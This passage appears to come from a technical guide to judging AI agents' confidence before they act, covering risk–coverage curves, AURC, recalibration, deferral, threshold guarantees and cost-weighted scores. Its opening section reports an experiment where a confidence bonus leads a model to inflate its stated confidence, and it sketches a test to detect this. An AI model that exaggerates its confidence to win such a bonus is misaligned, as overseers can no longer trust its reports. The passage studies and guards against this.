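A controlled experiment by Lovén and colleagues provides evidence that the incentive works as described. They had a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, produce up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and measured its confidence from its output probabilities. A program then selected the answer with the best payoff, calculated from the Brier score and a bonus for confidence above a threshold. Without the bonus, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier score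 (lower is better). With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as the Brier score, the Brier score was 41 percent worse than without the bonus. On questions where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66 percent of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 percent without selection. Two other small models gave the same overall results.

This shows that optimising the combined payoff produces the predicted exaggeration. It doesn't show that deployed agents exaggerate, because the researchers wrote the bonus into the selection rule and didn't train any model on it. Training might also fail to find the exaggerated report. With a sharp threshold, small exaggerations only incur a penalty, so a learning process that tries small changes may stay near the honest report.

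An evaluator can test for the incentive by asking for the agent's confidence in the same actions under two conditions. In the first, the evaluator tells the agent that its answer will only be recorded, and in the second, that the action will go ahead only if its confidence reaches 0.83. If the confidences bunch just above 0.83 in the second condition, scores from the first don't describe how the agent will behave when the company uses it.

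## Drawing the risk–coverage curve and choosing a threshold

The Brier score averages over every possible threshold, but the company will run its agent at only one. To choose that threshold, the company needs to know how many actions the agent would carry out at each threshold and how many of those would do harm. A *risk–coverage curve* plots these two quantities against each other.

To draw a risk–coverage curve, the evaluator sorts the proposed actions by confidence and accepts them one at a time, starting with the most confident. After each action, the evaluator plots the harm rate among the accepted actions against the *coverage*, the share of all proposed actions accepted so far. Lowering the threshold moves the agent along the curve toward higher coverage. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) credits this way of judging classifiers to El-Yaniv and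 Wiener (2010). *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies it to deep neural networks.

Agent B gives its first 800 actions the same confidence, so the evaluator cannot rank them by confidence and uses the group's average harm rate. Eight of the 800 do harm, so the curve stays at 1 percent up to 80 percent coverage. Beyond that, 46 percent of the added actions do harm. At 90 percent coverage, B has accepted 8 + 46 = 54 harmful actions out of 900, or 6 percent.

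| Coverage | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| 95% | 10% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Agents A and C both have a calibration error of zero, but their curves are far apart. A's curve is flat because declining its least confident actions has the same effect as declining actions at random. The curves of B and C cross at about 84 percent coverage, so B is safer if the company wants lower coverage and C is safer if it wants higher coverage. In practice, a threshold can set B's coverage only to 80 or 100 percent and C's only to 90 or 100 percent. Any coverage in between would require choosing at random among actions with equal confidence.

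The last column is the best possible curve, from an agent that ranks every good action above every harmful one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real curve lies from this ideal. Even perfect ordering has a price in coverage. If a share $\mu$ of proposed actions would do harm and the company wants a harm rate of at most $\alpha$, the agent must decline at least

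$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them, a limit that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives in a more general form. To get from 10 percent to 1 percent, any agent must decline at least 9.1 percent of its proposals. B declines 20 percent.

### The average and the next action

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents models that choose from a list of answers without writing out any reasoning. It reports these figures for one model on a sample from a public leaderboard. The figures measure the risk of a wrong answer, not of a harmful action.

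| Confidence at least | Coverage | Wrong answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 10.5% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the model is right on 95 percent of the answers it keeps, but that average includes the very confident ones. The answers the company gains by lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 are right only about 84 percent of the time.

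The same difference can mislead someone reading B's curve. At $K = 5$, an action is worth carrying out if its chance of harm is at most one in six, or 17 percent. B's last 200 actions have a harm rate of 46 percent, and declining them raises the total gain from 400 to 752, even though B's harm rate at full coverage is 10 percent, which is below the limit. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the harm rate among the actions that each step down in the threshold would add.

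The leaderboard sample also shows that a model with a lower calibration error can make more confident mistakes. The GLiDE model had a calibration error of 2.0 percent, and 0.72 percent of all its answers were wrong at a confidence of 0.95 or more. FlexDM had a calibration error of 4.4 percent, but only 0.25 percent of its answers were wrong at that confidence. This may be because FlexDM reports such high confidence less often, and comparing the two models at equal coverage would show whether that explains the difference.

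### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average harm rate over all coverages. A lower AURC is better, and it is 0.100 for A, 0.020 for B and 0.034 for C.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives far too much weight to errors at the top of the confidence ranking. If only the most confident of 1,000 actions does harm, the harm rate is 100 percent after one action and 50 percent after two. That action adds about 0.0075 to the AURC. A harmful action in 500th place adds about 0.0007, less than a tenth as much.

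This weighting can change which classifier scores better. In one test on small photographs, Traub and colleagues compared two classifiers with different confidence scores. One was more accurate and also ranked its errors better, but it had the worse AURC because it made a few very confident errors. Many of the photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so faulty labels can distort the AURC out of proportion to their number.

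Their alternative is the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk–coverage curve). At each coverage, it divides the number of harmful actions accepted by the number *proposed*, where the AURC divides by the number accepted. A harmful action in first place then counts only twice as much as one in 500th place. If $a$ is the share of proposed actions that would go well, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 .$$

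In the running example $a = 0.9$, so the AUGRC is 0.09 × (1 − AUROC) + 0.005. This gives 0.050 for A, 0.014 for B and 0.0185 for C. No agent with these proposals could score below 0.005.

Under this formula, the AUGRC ranks agents that propose the same actions exactly as the AUROC does, because $a$ is the same for all of them. It adds information to the AUROC only when the agents also differ in how often their proposals would do harm. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

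Both areas average over coverages that nobody would use. Half of the range lies below 50 percent coverage, where clerks would be handling most of the refunds. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area when some coverages are irrelevant. Between 80 and 90 percent coverage, B carries out an average of 31 harmful actions per 1,000 proposals and C an average of 25.5, so C does less harm in that range even though B has the better full area by either measure. If the company already knows the coverage it wants, it can just compare harm rates at that coverage.

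Neither the curve nor the area under it reflects how harmful each error is. A wrong date change raises the curve as much as a lost seat on a sold-out flight.

### Recalibration and the order of confidences

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so a recalibration that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Raw B and recalibrated B have the same curve, but at a threshold of 0.95 only recalibrated B ever acts. The company therefore can't tell from a good curve whether 0.95 means a 95 percent success rate. Fisch and colleagues address this with a second curve, which plots the calibration error among accepted cases against coverage.

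Rabanser and Papernot describe some exceptions. A method that replaces all the confidences in a bin with one value creates ties, so the agent must choose at random among actions it could previously rank. Isotonic regression also creates ties wherever its fitted curve is flat. Temperature scaling, the single-parameter method that Guo and colleagues favoured, can slightly reorder cases when a model chooses among several options. Suppose a model assigns 0.60 to one answer and spreads the rest evenly over eight alternatives, and in another case assigns 0.55 to an answer with a single alternative. Doubling the temperature reduces the first confidence to 0.30 but the second only to 0.53, so the second answer now ranks higher. This can't happen when the confidence concerns a single yes-or-no event, such as whether a refund goes well.

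In tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently lowered calibration error but left the distance from the perfect risk–coverage curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because it changed which cases ranked highest. A small test with the language model Gemma 3 showed the same pattern.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-14B short factual questions and had it estimate the probability that its answer was right. Here too, recalibration improved the Brier score of the estimates, from 0.314 to 0.189, but left the AUROC at 0.779. They then trained a separate version of the model to judge the answers, which raised the AUROC to 0.852. Averaged over two thresholds, the system with the trained judge answered 31 percent of questions instead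 of 20 percent, and its error rate fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

Methods that improve calibration *during* training can make the ordering worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several on image classifiers and concluded that most were useless or harmful for detecting errors. On one network, label smoothing, which trains towards targets slightly below full certainty, worsened the AURC from 0.0099 to 0.0245 and the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.82. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can leave correct and incorrect predictions closer together in confidence. These were older image models, but a developer who reports that new training halved an agent's calibration error should still have to show the risk–coverage curves from before and after.

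### Deferring by confidence or at random

Deferring decisions to somebody more reliable improves results even if the agent picks those decisions at random. To find out whether confidence helps, an evaluator should compare deferring the least confident decisions with deferring the same number at random.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) made this comparison with small, fast models that choose commands in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers to 600 questions. Each fast model passed the 30 percent of questions it was least confident about to a slower reasoning model, which was right 69 percent of the time.

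| Fast model | Accuracy alone | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy gained over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | +0.15 |
| Laya-v3, trained on the game | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.87 | +0.11 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The five models were about equally accurate, but deferring by confidence helped only the three whose confidence was informative. For the other two, it was no better than chance. Calibration error poorly predicted which models would benefit. Strands Decider was better calibrated than the typed-decisions version of Laya but gained nothing from deferring. Among the models not trained on the game, the two best calibrated had middling AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70.

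The +0.15 gain is somewhat inflated because Bailo picked the best model and the deferral rate on the same questions. Picking them on separate games gave +0.13, and shuffling the order of the answer options reduced that to +0.08. A model's gain still correlated with its AUROC in both orders, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

Laya's base version also shows how an overall AUROC can mislead. Its confidence was high in fights and at doors, which it handled well, and low for exits and item collection, which it handled badly. Within a single kind of situation, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. A booking agent's confidence could be high for every date change and low for every cancellation. Its overall curve would look good, but no threshold would separate the harmful cancellations from the others. The evaluator should draw a separate curve for each type of action.

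The benefit also depends on who receives the case. Another model in the study was right 86 percent of the time on its own. Deferring the 30 percent of cases it was least confident about to the weaker reasoning model beat random deferral by 0.03 but lowered accuracy to 84 percent. Lin and colleagues note that the best deferral rule depends on more than the model's uncertainty. A refund request that the agent is unsure about may be just as hard for the clerk.

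Deferring can work well when the model receiving the decision is stronger. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model defers to a larger one when its own uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Bailo reports that the combined system matched the larger model in two simulated environments while deferring about 15 percent of decisions.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The threshold $K/(K+1)$ requires a harm cost, and companies sometimes can't agree on one. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot. They instead let the user choose a tolerable error rate, then look for the threshold that gives the highest coverage without exceeding that rate. This again requires a good ranking but not calibration.

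The observed harm rate isn't enough for this, since a test may be lucky. Suppose the company fixes a threshold in advance, the agent carries out $m$ test actions at that threshold, and $k$ of them do harm. The upper limit $b$ on the true harm rate is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta .$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer harmful actions if the true rate is $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a true rate above $b$ would produce a result this good less than 5 percent of the time. For B's 8 harmful actions in 800, $b$ is 1.8 percent. The company can claim with 95 percent confidence that B's harm rate is below that limit, but not that it is below 1 percent.

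If the company tries several thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, that threshold is more likely to look safe by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce this risk by using a binary search, which halves the range of thresholds at each step. With $n$ test actions, the search tries about $\log_2 n$ thresholds, and they divide $\delta$ by that number. For 1,000 actions, the search takes ten steps, so $\delta$ becomes 0.005 and B's limit rises to 2.3 percent.

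They tested the method on an image classifier with an error rate of about 6 percent, using roughly 5,000 images to choose thresholds and another 5,000 to check them. They required 99.9 percent confidence that the error rate on answered images would stay within the target. With a target of 1 percent, the classifier answered 79 percent of the new images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. With a target of 5 percent, it answered 96 percent and got 4.9 percent of those wrong.

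Some newer methods offer guarantees that sound similar but are weaker. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that its guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets one might have drawn, not for each one. A company that calibrates once may therefore, by chance, get a threshold that lets the harm rate exceed the limit. Terven and colleagues also distinguish between limiting errors as a share of all questions and limiting them as a share of the questions answered. An agent that acts on a tenth of its proposals and does harm in half of those cases satisfies a 5 percent limit on harm across all proposals.

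### How many actions a rare harm requires

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the actions carried out do harm. This is a natural requirement if $K$ is about 1,000, since at that rate the harm cancels out the gain. In the best case, the test finds no harmful actions at all, and the equation reduces to

$$(1-b)^m = \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-b)} .$$

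With $b = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $m$ is about 3,000. Only actions the agent carries out count toward $m$, so at 80 percent coverage the test needs about 3,750 proposals. One harmful action raises the requirement to about 4,700 actions, and two raise it to about 6,300. If the company uses the same data to choose the threshold, it needs about 5,600 actions with no harm.

An agent that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test. If its true rate of harmful actions is 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 actions without harm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. The company should therefore plan for a larger test that allows a few harmful actions, unless it expects the agent's rate to be far below the limit.

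The calculation also assumes the actions are independent. Three thousand refunds from a hundred long conversations contain less information than 3,000 from separate customers, because the agent may repeat one misunderstanding throughout a conversation.

Published tests are often much smaller. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a gate that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The gate approved none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the test. By the same formula, this result is compatible with a true approval rate of up to 2.1 percent, or about 1 in 48.

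### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that future actions resemble the test actions. A change in the mix of cases alone can break them. Suppose 90 percent of the refunds an agent issues are for domestic fares, with a harm rate of 0.5 percent, and 10 percent are for international fares, with a harm rate of 5.5 percent. The overall harm rate is 1 percent. If half of the refunds are international during the summer, the overall rate rises to 3 percent, even though the agent handles each kind of fare as before.

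*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for language models' tool calls, bounds how much a shift in the distribution of cases can raise the harm rate. If a threshold keeps the average harm rate within $\alpha$ on the old cases, it keeps the rate on the new ones within $\alpha$ plus the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and the distance is 0.05, the new limit is 0.051, or 51 times the old one. This is a worst case, but it means that even a small shift can make a guarantee about rare harms useless.

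Recent experiments suggest that the problem is common. Terven and colleagues calibrated their model's confidence on one set of factual questions and applied the same calibration to another. At a threshold of 0.65, the error rate among the answers given rose from 23 to 63 percent, even though the model answered only 21 percent of questions instead of 40 percent. Strict grading exaggerates both error rates, since a partial review found correct answers marked wrong in both sets. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a fixed threshold exceeded its risk limit in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

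The order of cases can matter too. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested threshold methods on medical exam questions arranged in different orders, such as from easy to hard. Two established methods exceeded a 20 percent error limit in all ten runs. The study's own method, which is designed to stay within the limit at every point in the sequence, never exceeded it.

A stricter threshold can restore safety but greatly reduce coverage. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compared two rules for setting the threshold on the same risk scores in shifted environments. With a 5 percent error limit, one rule gave 50 percent coverage but exceeded the limit in 6 of 27 tests. The other never exceeded it but gave only 1.4 percent coverage.

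Some thresholds do transfer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one test of factual accuracy in long answers and applied them to another, and the error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets. The similarity of the two tests probably helped. Derner's robot gate transferred only partly. It was fitted on household instructions, where its losses were significantly lower than those of simpler alternatives in all 18 comparisons. When Derner moved it unchanged to a factory cell and a mobile robot, its losses were significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher.

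If the company knows which groups of cases may become more common, it can set a threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this by shifting the mix towards harder questions. With a single threshold, one model's average error rate was 9.9 percent, just within the 10 percent limit, but nearly half of the trials exceeded it. Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions keep each group within its limit whatever the mix. But each group then needs its own sample, which for a limit of 1 in 1,000 means another 3,000 harmless actions per group. With ten groups at 95 percent confidence each, the chance that at least one group exceeds its limit can be as high as 40 percent if the tests are independent.

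Group thresholds don't help against a new kind of case, such as a fraud that didn't exist when the company ran its test. A shift can also worsen the ranking itself, which a new threshold can't fix. Rabanser and Papernot found that the curves of image classifiers moved further from the ideal as the images were corrupted more severely, so the ranking became worse at separating errors from correct answers.

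*Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that recalibrating on labelled cases from the new distribution restores the guarantee. The company sees the outcomes of the refunds it issues, so it can at least notice when those refunds cause harm more often. This is slow for rare harms, since collecting 3,000 new outcomes at 100 refunds a day takes a month. Until then, the company should send more of the affected cases to a person.

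## Weighting results by the cost of harm and of declining

A risk–coverage curve counts every harmful action as one error, however much it costs the company. To compare the value of agents, the evaluator can fix the harm cost $K$, let each agent act whenever its confidence reaches the threshold $K/(K+1)$, and add up the gains and losses.

### Total gain at a stated harm cost

For the 1,000 proposed actions, the totals are as follows.

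| Harm cost $K$ | Threshold | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, recalibrated | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 846 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 400 | 752 | 752 | 738 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 632 | 333 |

C is best at $K = 1$. B is best at $K = 5$, with or without recalibration. At $K = 20$, B is best only with recalibration, because raw B never acts. Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score each rank the agents in one fixed order, but no single order is right at all three values of $K$.

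The ranking changes because the agents carry out different numbers of harmful actions. At harm costs above about 1.2, recalibrated B carries out 792 good actions and 8 harmful ones, for a total of $792 - 8K$. C's total is $873 - 27K$, which starts higher but falls faster as $K$ rises, so B overtakes C at $K \approx 4.3$. C declines everything above $K = 32$, and recalibrated B does the same above $K = 99$.

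These totals rest on small counts of harmful actions, and they depend more on those few events as $K$ grows. At $K = 5$, B leads C by 14, and three more harmful actions among B's 800 would erase that lead. At $K = 20$, replacing one good action with a harmful one lowers the total by 21. Given the uncertainty in B's true failure rate, its 8 harmful actions could have been anywhere from about 4 to 16, so recalibrated B's total of 632 could easily have been 460 or 710.

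### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the same calculation to medicine in 2006 under the name *net benefit*. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose risk of disease is at least $t$. Then, for $n$ patients,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{sick patients treated}}{n} - \frac{\text{healthy patients treated}}{n} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t} .$$

A doctor who treats patients once their risk of disease reaches 10 percent is willing to accept nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts 1/9 as much as a necessary one. For an agent, good actions carried out correspond to sick patients treated, and harmful actions carried out correspond to healthy patients treated. The factor $t/(1-t)$, which is 1/9 for the doctor, becomes $K$, and net benefit is the total gain divided by the number of proposals. Recalibrated B's net benefit at $K = 5$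 is 0.752.

Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit against the threshold in a *decision curve*, alongside two reference policies, treating everybody and treating nobody. The same references are useful for agents. Carrying out all 1,000 actions gains $900 - 100K$ and declining them all gains nothing, so a company with no information about individual cases should allow every action if $K$ is at most 9 and none if it is higher.

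Agent A does this at every harm cost, so it is no better than a rule that ignores the details of the case. Its total of 800 at $K = 1$ is high only because most proposals are good. At $K = 5$, B adds 352 to the better reference policy and C adds 338. At $K = 1$, C adds 46 and B adds nothing, since B also carries out every action. An evaluator who reports total gain instead of these differences should at least include the better reference policy's total.

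### Averaging over every harm cost

If the company can't name $K$, the evaluator can show it the whole curve. Anyone who needs a single number has to average, and *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for language models that may answer a question or abstain. Its Behavioral Alignment Score gives 1 for a correct answer, $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then averages evenly over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1.

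The penalty $t/(1-t)$ is again $K$. An agent with confidence $s$ acts at every threshold up to $s$, so one action contributes

$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s \quad\text{(good)}, \qquad \int_0^s \frac{-t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) \quad\text{(harmful)} .$$

The score is the mean of these contributions. A good action at a confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.9. A harmful one contributes −1.4 at the same confidence and −3.6 at 0.99. An agent that always states zero confidence never acts and scores zero, so a negative score means the agent did worse, averaged over thresholds, than if it had declined everything.

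The score is also strictly proper. If an action goes well with probability $p$, the expected contribution from reporting $s$ is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope in $s$, $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, is positive when $s$ is below $p$ and negative when $s$ is above it, so the expected contribution is highest when the agent honestly reports $s = p$.

The score is therefore related to the Brier and logarithmic scores. A perfect agent would score 0.9 on the 1,000 actions. An agent's shortfall from 0.9 is its decision loss over all thresholds, weighted by $1/(1-t)$, whereas the Brier score weights all thresholds evenly. With this weight, a good action is worth 1 regardless of the cost of harm, which suits the travel company.

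As with the Brier score, half of the thresholds correspond to harm costs below 1. For riskier settings, Wu and colleagues let the evaluator weight the thresholds, for example by $3t^2$, which puts only an eighth of the weight on harm costs below 1. Honest reports remain uniquely best as long as practically every threshold has some weight.

| Agent | Even weight | Weight $3t^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.670 | 0.430 |
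| B | 0.731 | 0.556 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.792 | 0.708 |
| C | 0.782 | 0.654 |

Recalibrated B now beats C, which had the better Brier and logarithmic scores. C's advantage of 0.017 at thresholds below 0.81 is smaller than B's advantage of 0.026 above 0.81. The average can't replace the table of totals, because C remains the better choice for any company with a harm cost of 2.

### Twelve models under the score

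Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, to answer questions and give their confidence. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). The errors are wrong answers, not harmful actions, and the models are well behind current ones, but the results are still useful for comparing the metrics.

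| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| AIME | Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 0.528 | 0.82 | −3.81 |
| AIME | Mistral Medium | 30.0% | 0.548 | 0.50 | −1.42 |
| AIME | GPT-4o | 11.7% | 0.738 | 0.77 | −5.06 |
| AIME | Mistral Small | 5.0% | 0.625 | 0.88 | −1.68 |

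On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost identical accuracy, calibration error and AURC, but Llama scored far lower because of wrong answers it gave with near-certainty. On AIME, GPT-4o got more problems right than Mistral Small but scored much worse for the same reason. All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA. A score below zero means that a user who followed the model's stated confidence would on average have done better to ignore every answer.

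The size of these negative scores depends partly on the chosen cap on confidence. A wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, which limits the loss to 8.2. A cap of 0.99999 would raise the loss for each such error by 2.3. For models that often claim complete certainty, the evaluator should report the cap and the number of errors at the cap.

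Across models and tests, the Behavioral Alignment Score also correlates closely with the logarithmic score, because current models are overconfident much more often than underconfident and both scores penalize confident errors heavily. The two scores can differ when a model is underconfident. For example, if two models each give one right and one wrong answer, and one states a confidence of 0.999 for both answers while the other states 0.001 for both, they get the same logarithmic score, but their Behavioral Alignment Scores are −2.45 and 0.0005. The second model almost never answers, so it does no damage but is almost useless.

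Recalibration can produce the same result. Isotonic regression raised Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.02 and cut its calibration error from 0.68 to 0.015. A model that is right 19.4 percent of the time and always states a confidence of 0.194 would also score $0.194 + 0.806 \ln 0.806 = 0.02$. So recalibration removed the negative score but left Llama's confidence little more useful than Agent A's.

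### Gains from tool calls at three levels of risk

*MICE for CATs* (2025), a study of confidence in tool calls, separates the two effects more clearly because it reports the gain at particular harm costs. It allows the value of withholding a call to depend on whether the call was correct, but its tests set that value to zero in both cases, so the threshold is again $K/(K+1)$. The study reports the average gain per proposed call, which it calls the *expected tool-calling utility*, at harm costs of 1/9, 1 and 9, where the thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

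Three small Llama models wrote calls to 50 tools, and a call counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference. The simplest confidence estimate, raw confidence, was the product of the probabilities of the words in the call. The second recalibrated raw confidence using a histogram of past success rates. The third, MICE, decoded an answer from each of the model's intermediate layers and measured how closely each answer resembled the final call. It then gave these similarities and the raw confidence to a trained classifier. The results below are for Llama 3 8B with a random forest as the classifier.

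| Confidence estimate | Calibration error | Gain at $K = 1/9$ | Gain at $K = 1$ | Gain at $K = 9$ | Average over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 | 0.001 |
| Recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| MICE | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |

The last two estimates are equally well calibrated, but MICE gains three times as much at $K = 1$. At $K = 9$, recalibration removes a serious loss but only matches the gain from declining every call, while MICE identifies some calls worth making. At $K = 1/9$, the estimates hardly differ because an agent should execute nearly every call, so a test at that level would have missed the improvement.

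The advantage of MICE at $K = 9$ was statistically significant for two of the three models. On tools absent from the classifier's training data, however, MICE did only about as well as plain recalibration. A company that regularly adds tools to its agent should therefore measure the gain on new tools separately.

The last column of the table averages the gain evenly over thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999. Apart from that cut-off, this average is the same as the Behavioral Alignment Score.

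### Calibration relative to a decision

The expected gain is also a forecast that can be checked against the actual gain. At $K = 5$, raw B carries out 800 actions at a stated confidence of 0.90, which implies a gain of $0.9 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ per action, or 320 in total. The actual gain is 752. A company that relied on B's forecast might cancel a profitable project.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, turn this comparison into a measure called *utility calibration*. Let $v_i$ be the utility that the forecast implies for case $i$, and $u_i$ the utility the user actually gets. The error is the worst total gap over any interval $I$ of expected utility,

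$$\max_I \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,:\, v_i \in I} (u_i - v_i) \right| .$$

For raw B at $K = 5$ this is $(752 - 320)/1000 = 0.43$. At $K = 2$, B expects a gain of 20 from its 200 doubtful actions and loses 76, while its other 800 actions earn 216 more than expected. The larger gap sets the error, at 0.22. (Hegazy and colleagues scale utilities to lie between −1 and 1, so these figures are comparable with each other but not with theirs.)

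A low error guarantees that the user's expectations are about right. It also limits how much the user could gain by applying any order-preserving adjustment to the expected utilities before comparing them with a cut-off. It doesn't guarantee good decisions, and Hegazy and colleagues say explicitly that they put reliable estimates first. At $K = 20$, raw B declines everything, so its expected and actual utilities are both zero. Its utility calibration is therefore perfect, even though recalibration would have gained 632.

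An evaluator with a sandbox can expose this mistake by defining utility as the result of acting, whether or not the agent acted. Raw B's predictions then imply an expected loss of 1.1 on each of the 800 actions, which would have gained 0.79 each on average.

Utility calibration needs a stated utility, or a set of them. *Decision calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, covers every possible loss function for decisions with up to a given number of options. For each loss function, the loss a user expects from following the forecast must equal the average loss they incur. Users can then predict their average loss whatever their loss function, and none would do better by acting as if they had a different one. When the choice is between acting and declining, and the action either succeeds or fails, matching average confidence to the success rate over every interval of confidence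 is sufficient. Rossellini and colleagues' Cutoff Calibration Error measures departures from this match. With many possible outcomes, such as different kinds of harm, decision calibration quickly becomes impractical to measure.

Kleinberg and colleagues' *U-calibration* (2023) covers forecasts made one after another for users whose costs are unknown. It requires that every such user who trusts the forecasts do nearly as well as with the best single action chosen in hindsight. For the booking agent, the single actions are to carry out everything or to decline everything, so Agent A meets this standard at every harm cost. Agent A also satisfies utility and decision calibration. A company with unknown costs can use these three guarantees to judge how far to trust a forecast, but the forecast's value still depends on the gain over the reference policies.

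### If the harm cost is a guess

A common objection is that someone has to make up a value for $K$. Derner concedes this for the robot gate CATWAY, describing the losses behind it as a stated preference, not an estimate. Leaving $K$ out only hides the guess, because accuracy implies $K = 1$ and the Brier score implies a particular spread of harm costs.

It is better to report a range of cost ratios. The travel company can choose between C and recalibrated B without knowing whether a wrong refund costs 8 or 15 times what a good one gains, because B is ahead at both ratios. It needs a careful estimate only if the plausible range includes 4.3, where the ranking changes.

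Derner first set the loss from carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20, then recalculated his results with values from 5 to 100. In the two new robot settings, his gate's average loss stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. The average loss of a simpler gate, which relied only on a vote among ten sampled answers, was 0.059 at a value of 5 and 0.224 at 100. Reporting results for only one value would have been misleading, because the two gates are practically equal at 5 and far apart at 100.

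The same applies to the loss assigned to declining. When Derner raised the losses for unnecessary questions, for example from 1 to 2 for a question about a clear instruction, his gate's average loss on household instructions rose from 0.277 to 0.432. If an agent avoids harm by asking many questions, its average loss depends heavily on the loss assigned to each question.

A wrong guess about the harm cost also affects some agents much more than others. Suppose the company sets the threshold for $K = 5$ and the true harm cost is 20. Agent A carries out all 1,000 actions and loses 1,100. Recalibrated B and C make the same decisions at both thresholds, so they still gain 632 and 333. The evaluator can test for this by choosing the threshold with one harm cost and scoring the results with another. Publishing the numbers of good and harmful actions carried out at each threshold lets readers apply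 their own costs.

### If some errors cost more than others

So far, every harmful action has had the same cost. Suppose instead that the 800 actions at the top of recalibrated B's ranking are 700 date changes with $K = 1$ and 100 cancellations with $K = 20$. If all 8 failures are date changes, the total gain is $792 - 8 = 784$. If all 8 are cancellations, it is $792 - 160 = 632$. B's confidence is 0.99 for all 800 actions, so its ECE, AUROC, Brier score and risk–coverage curve are the same in both cases. An evaluator who used the average harm cost of 3.4 would report 765 for both.

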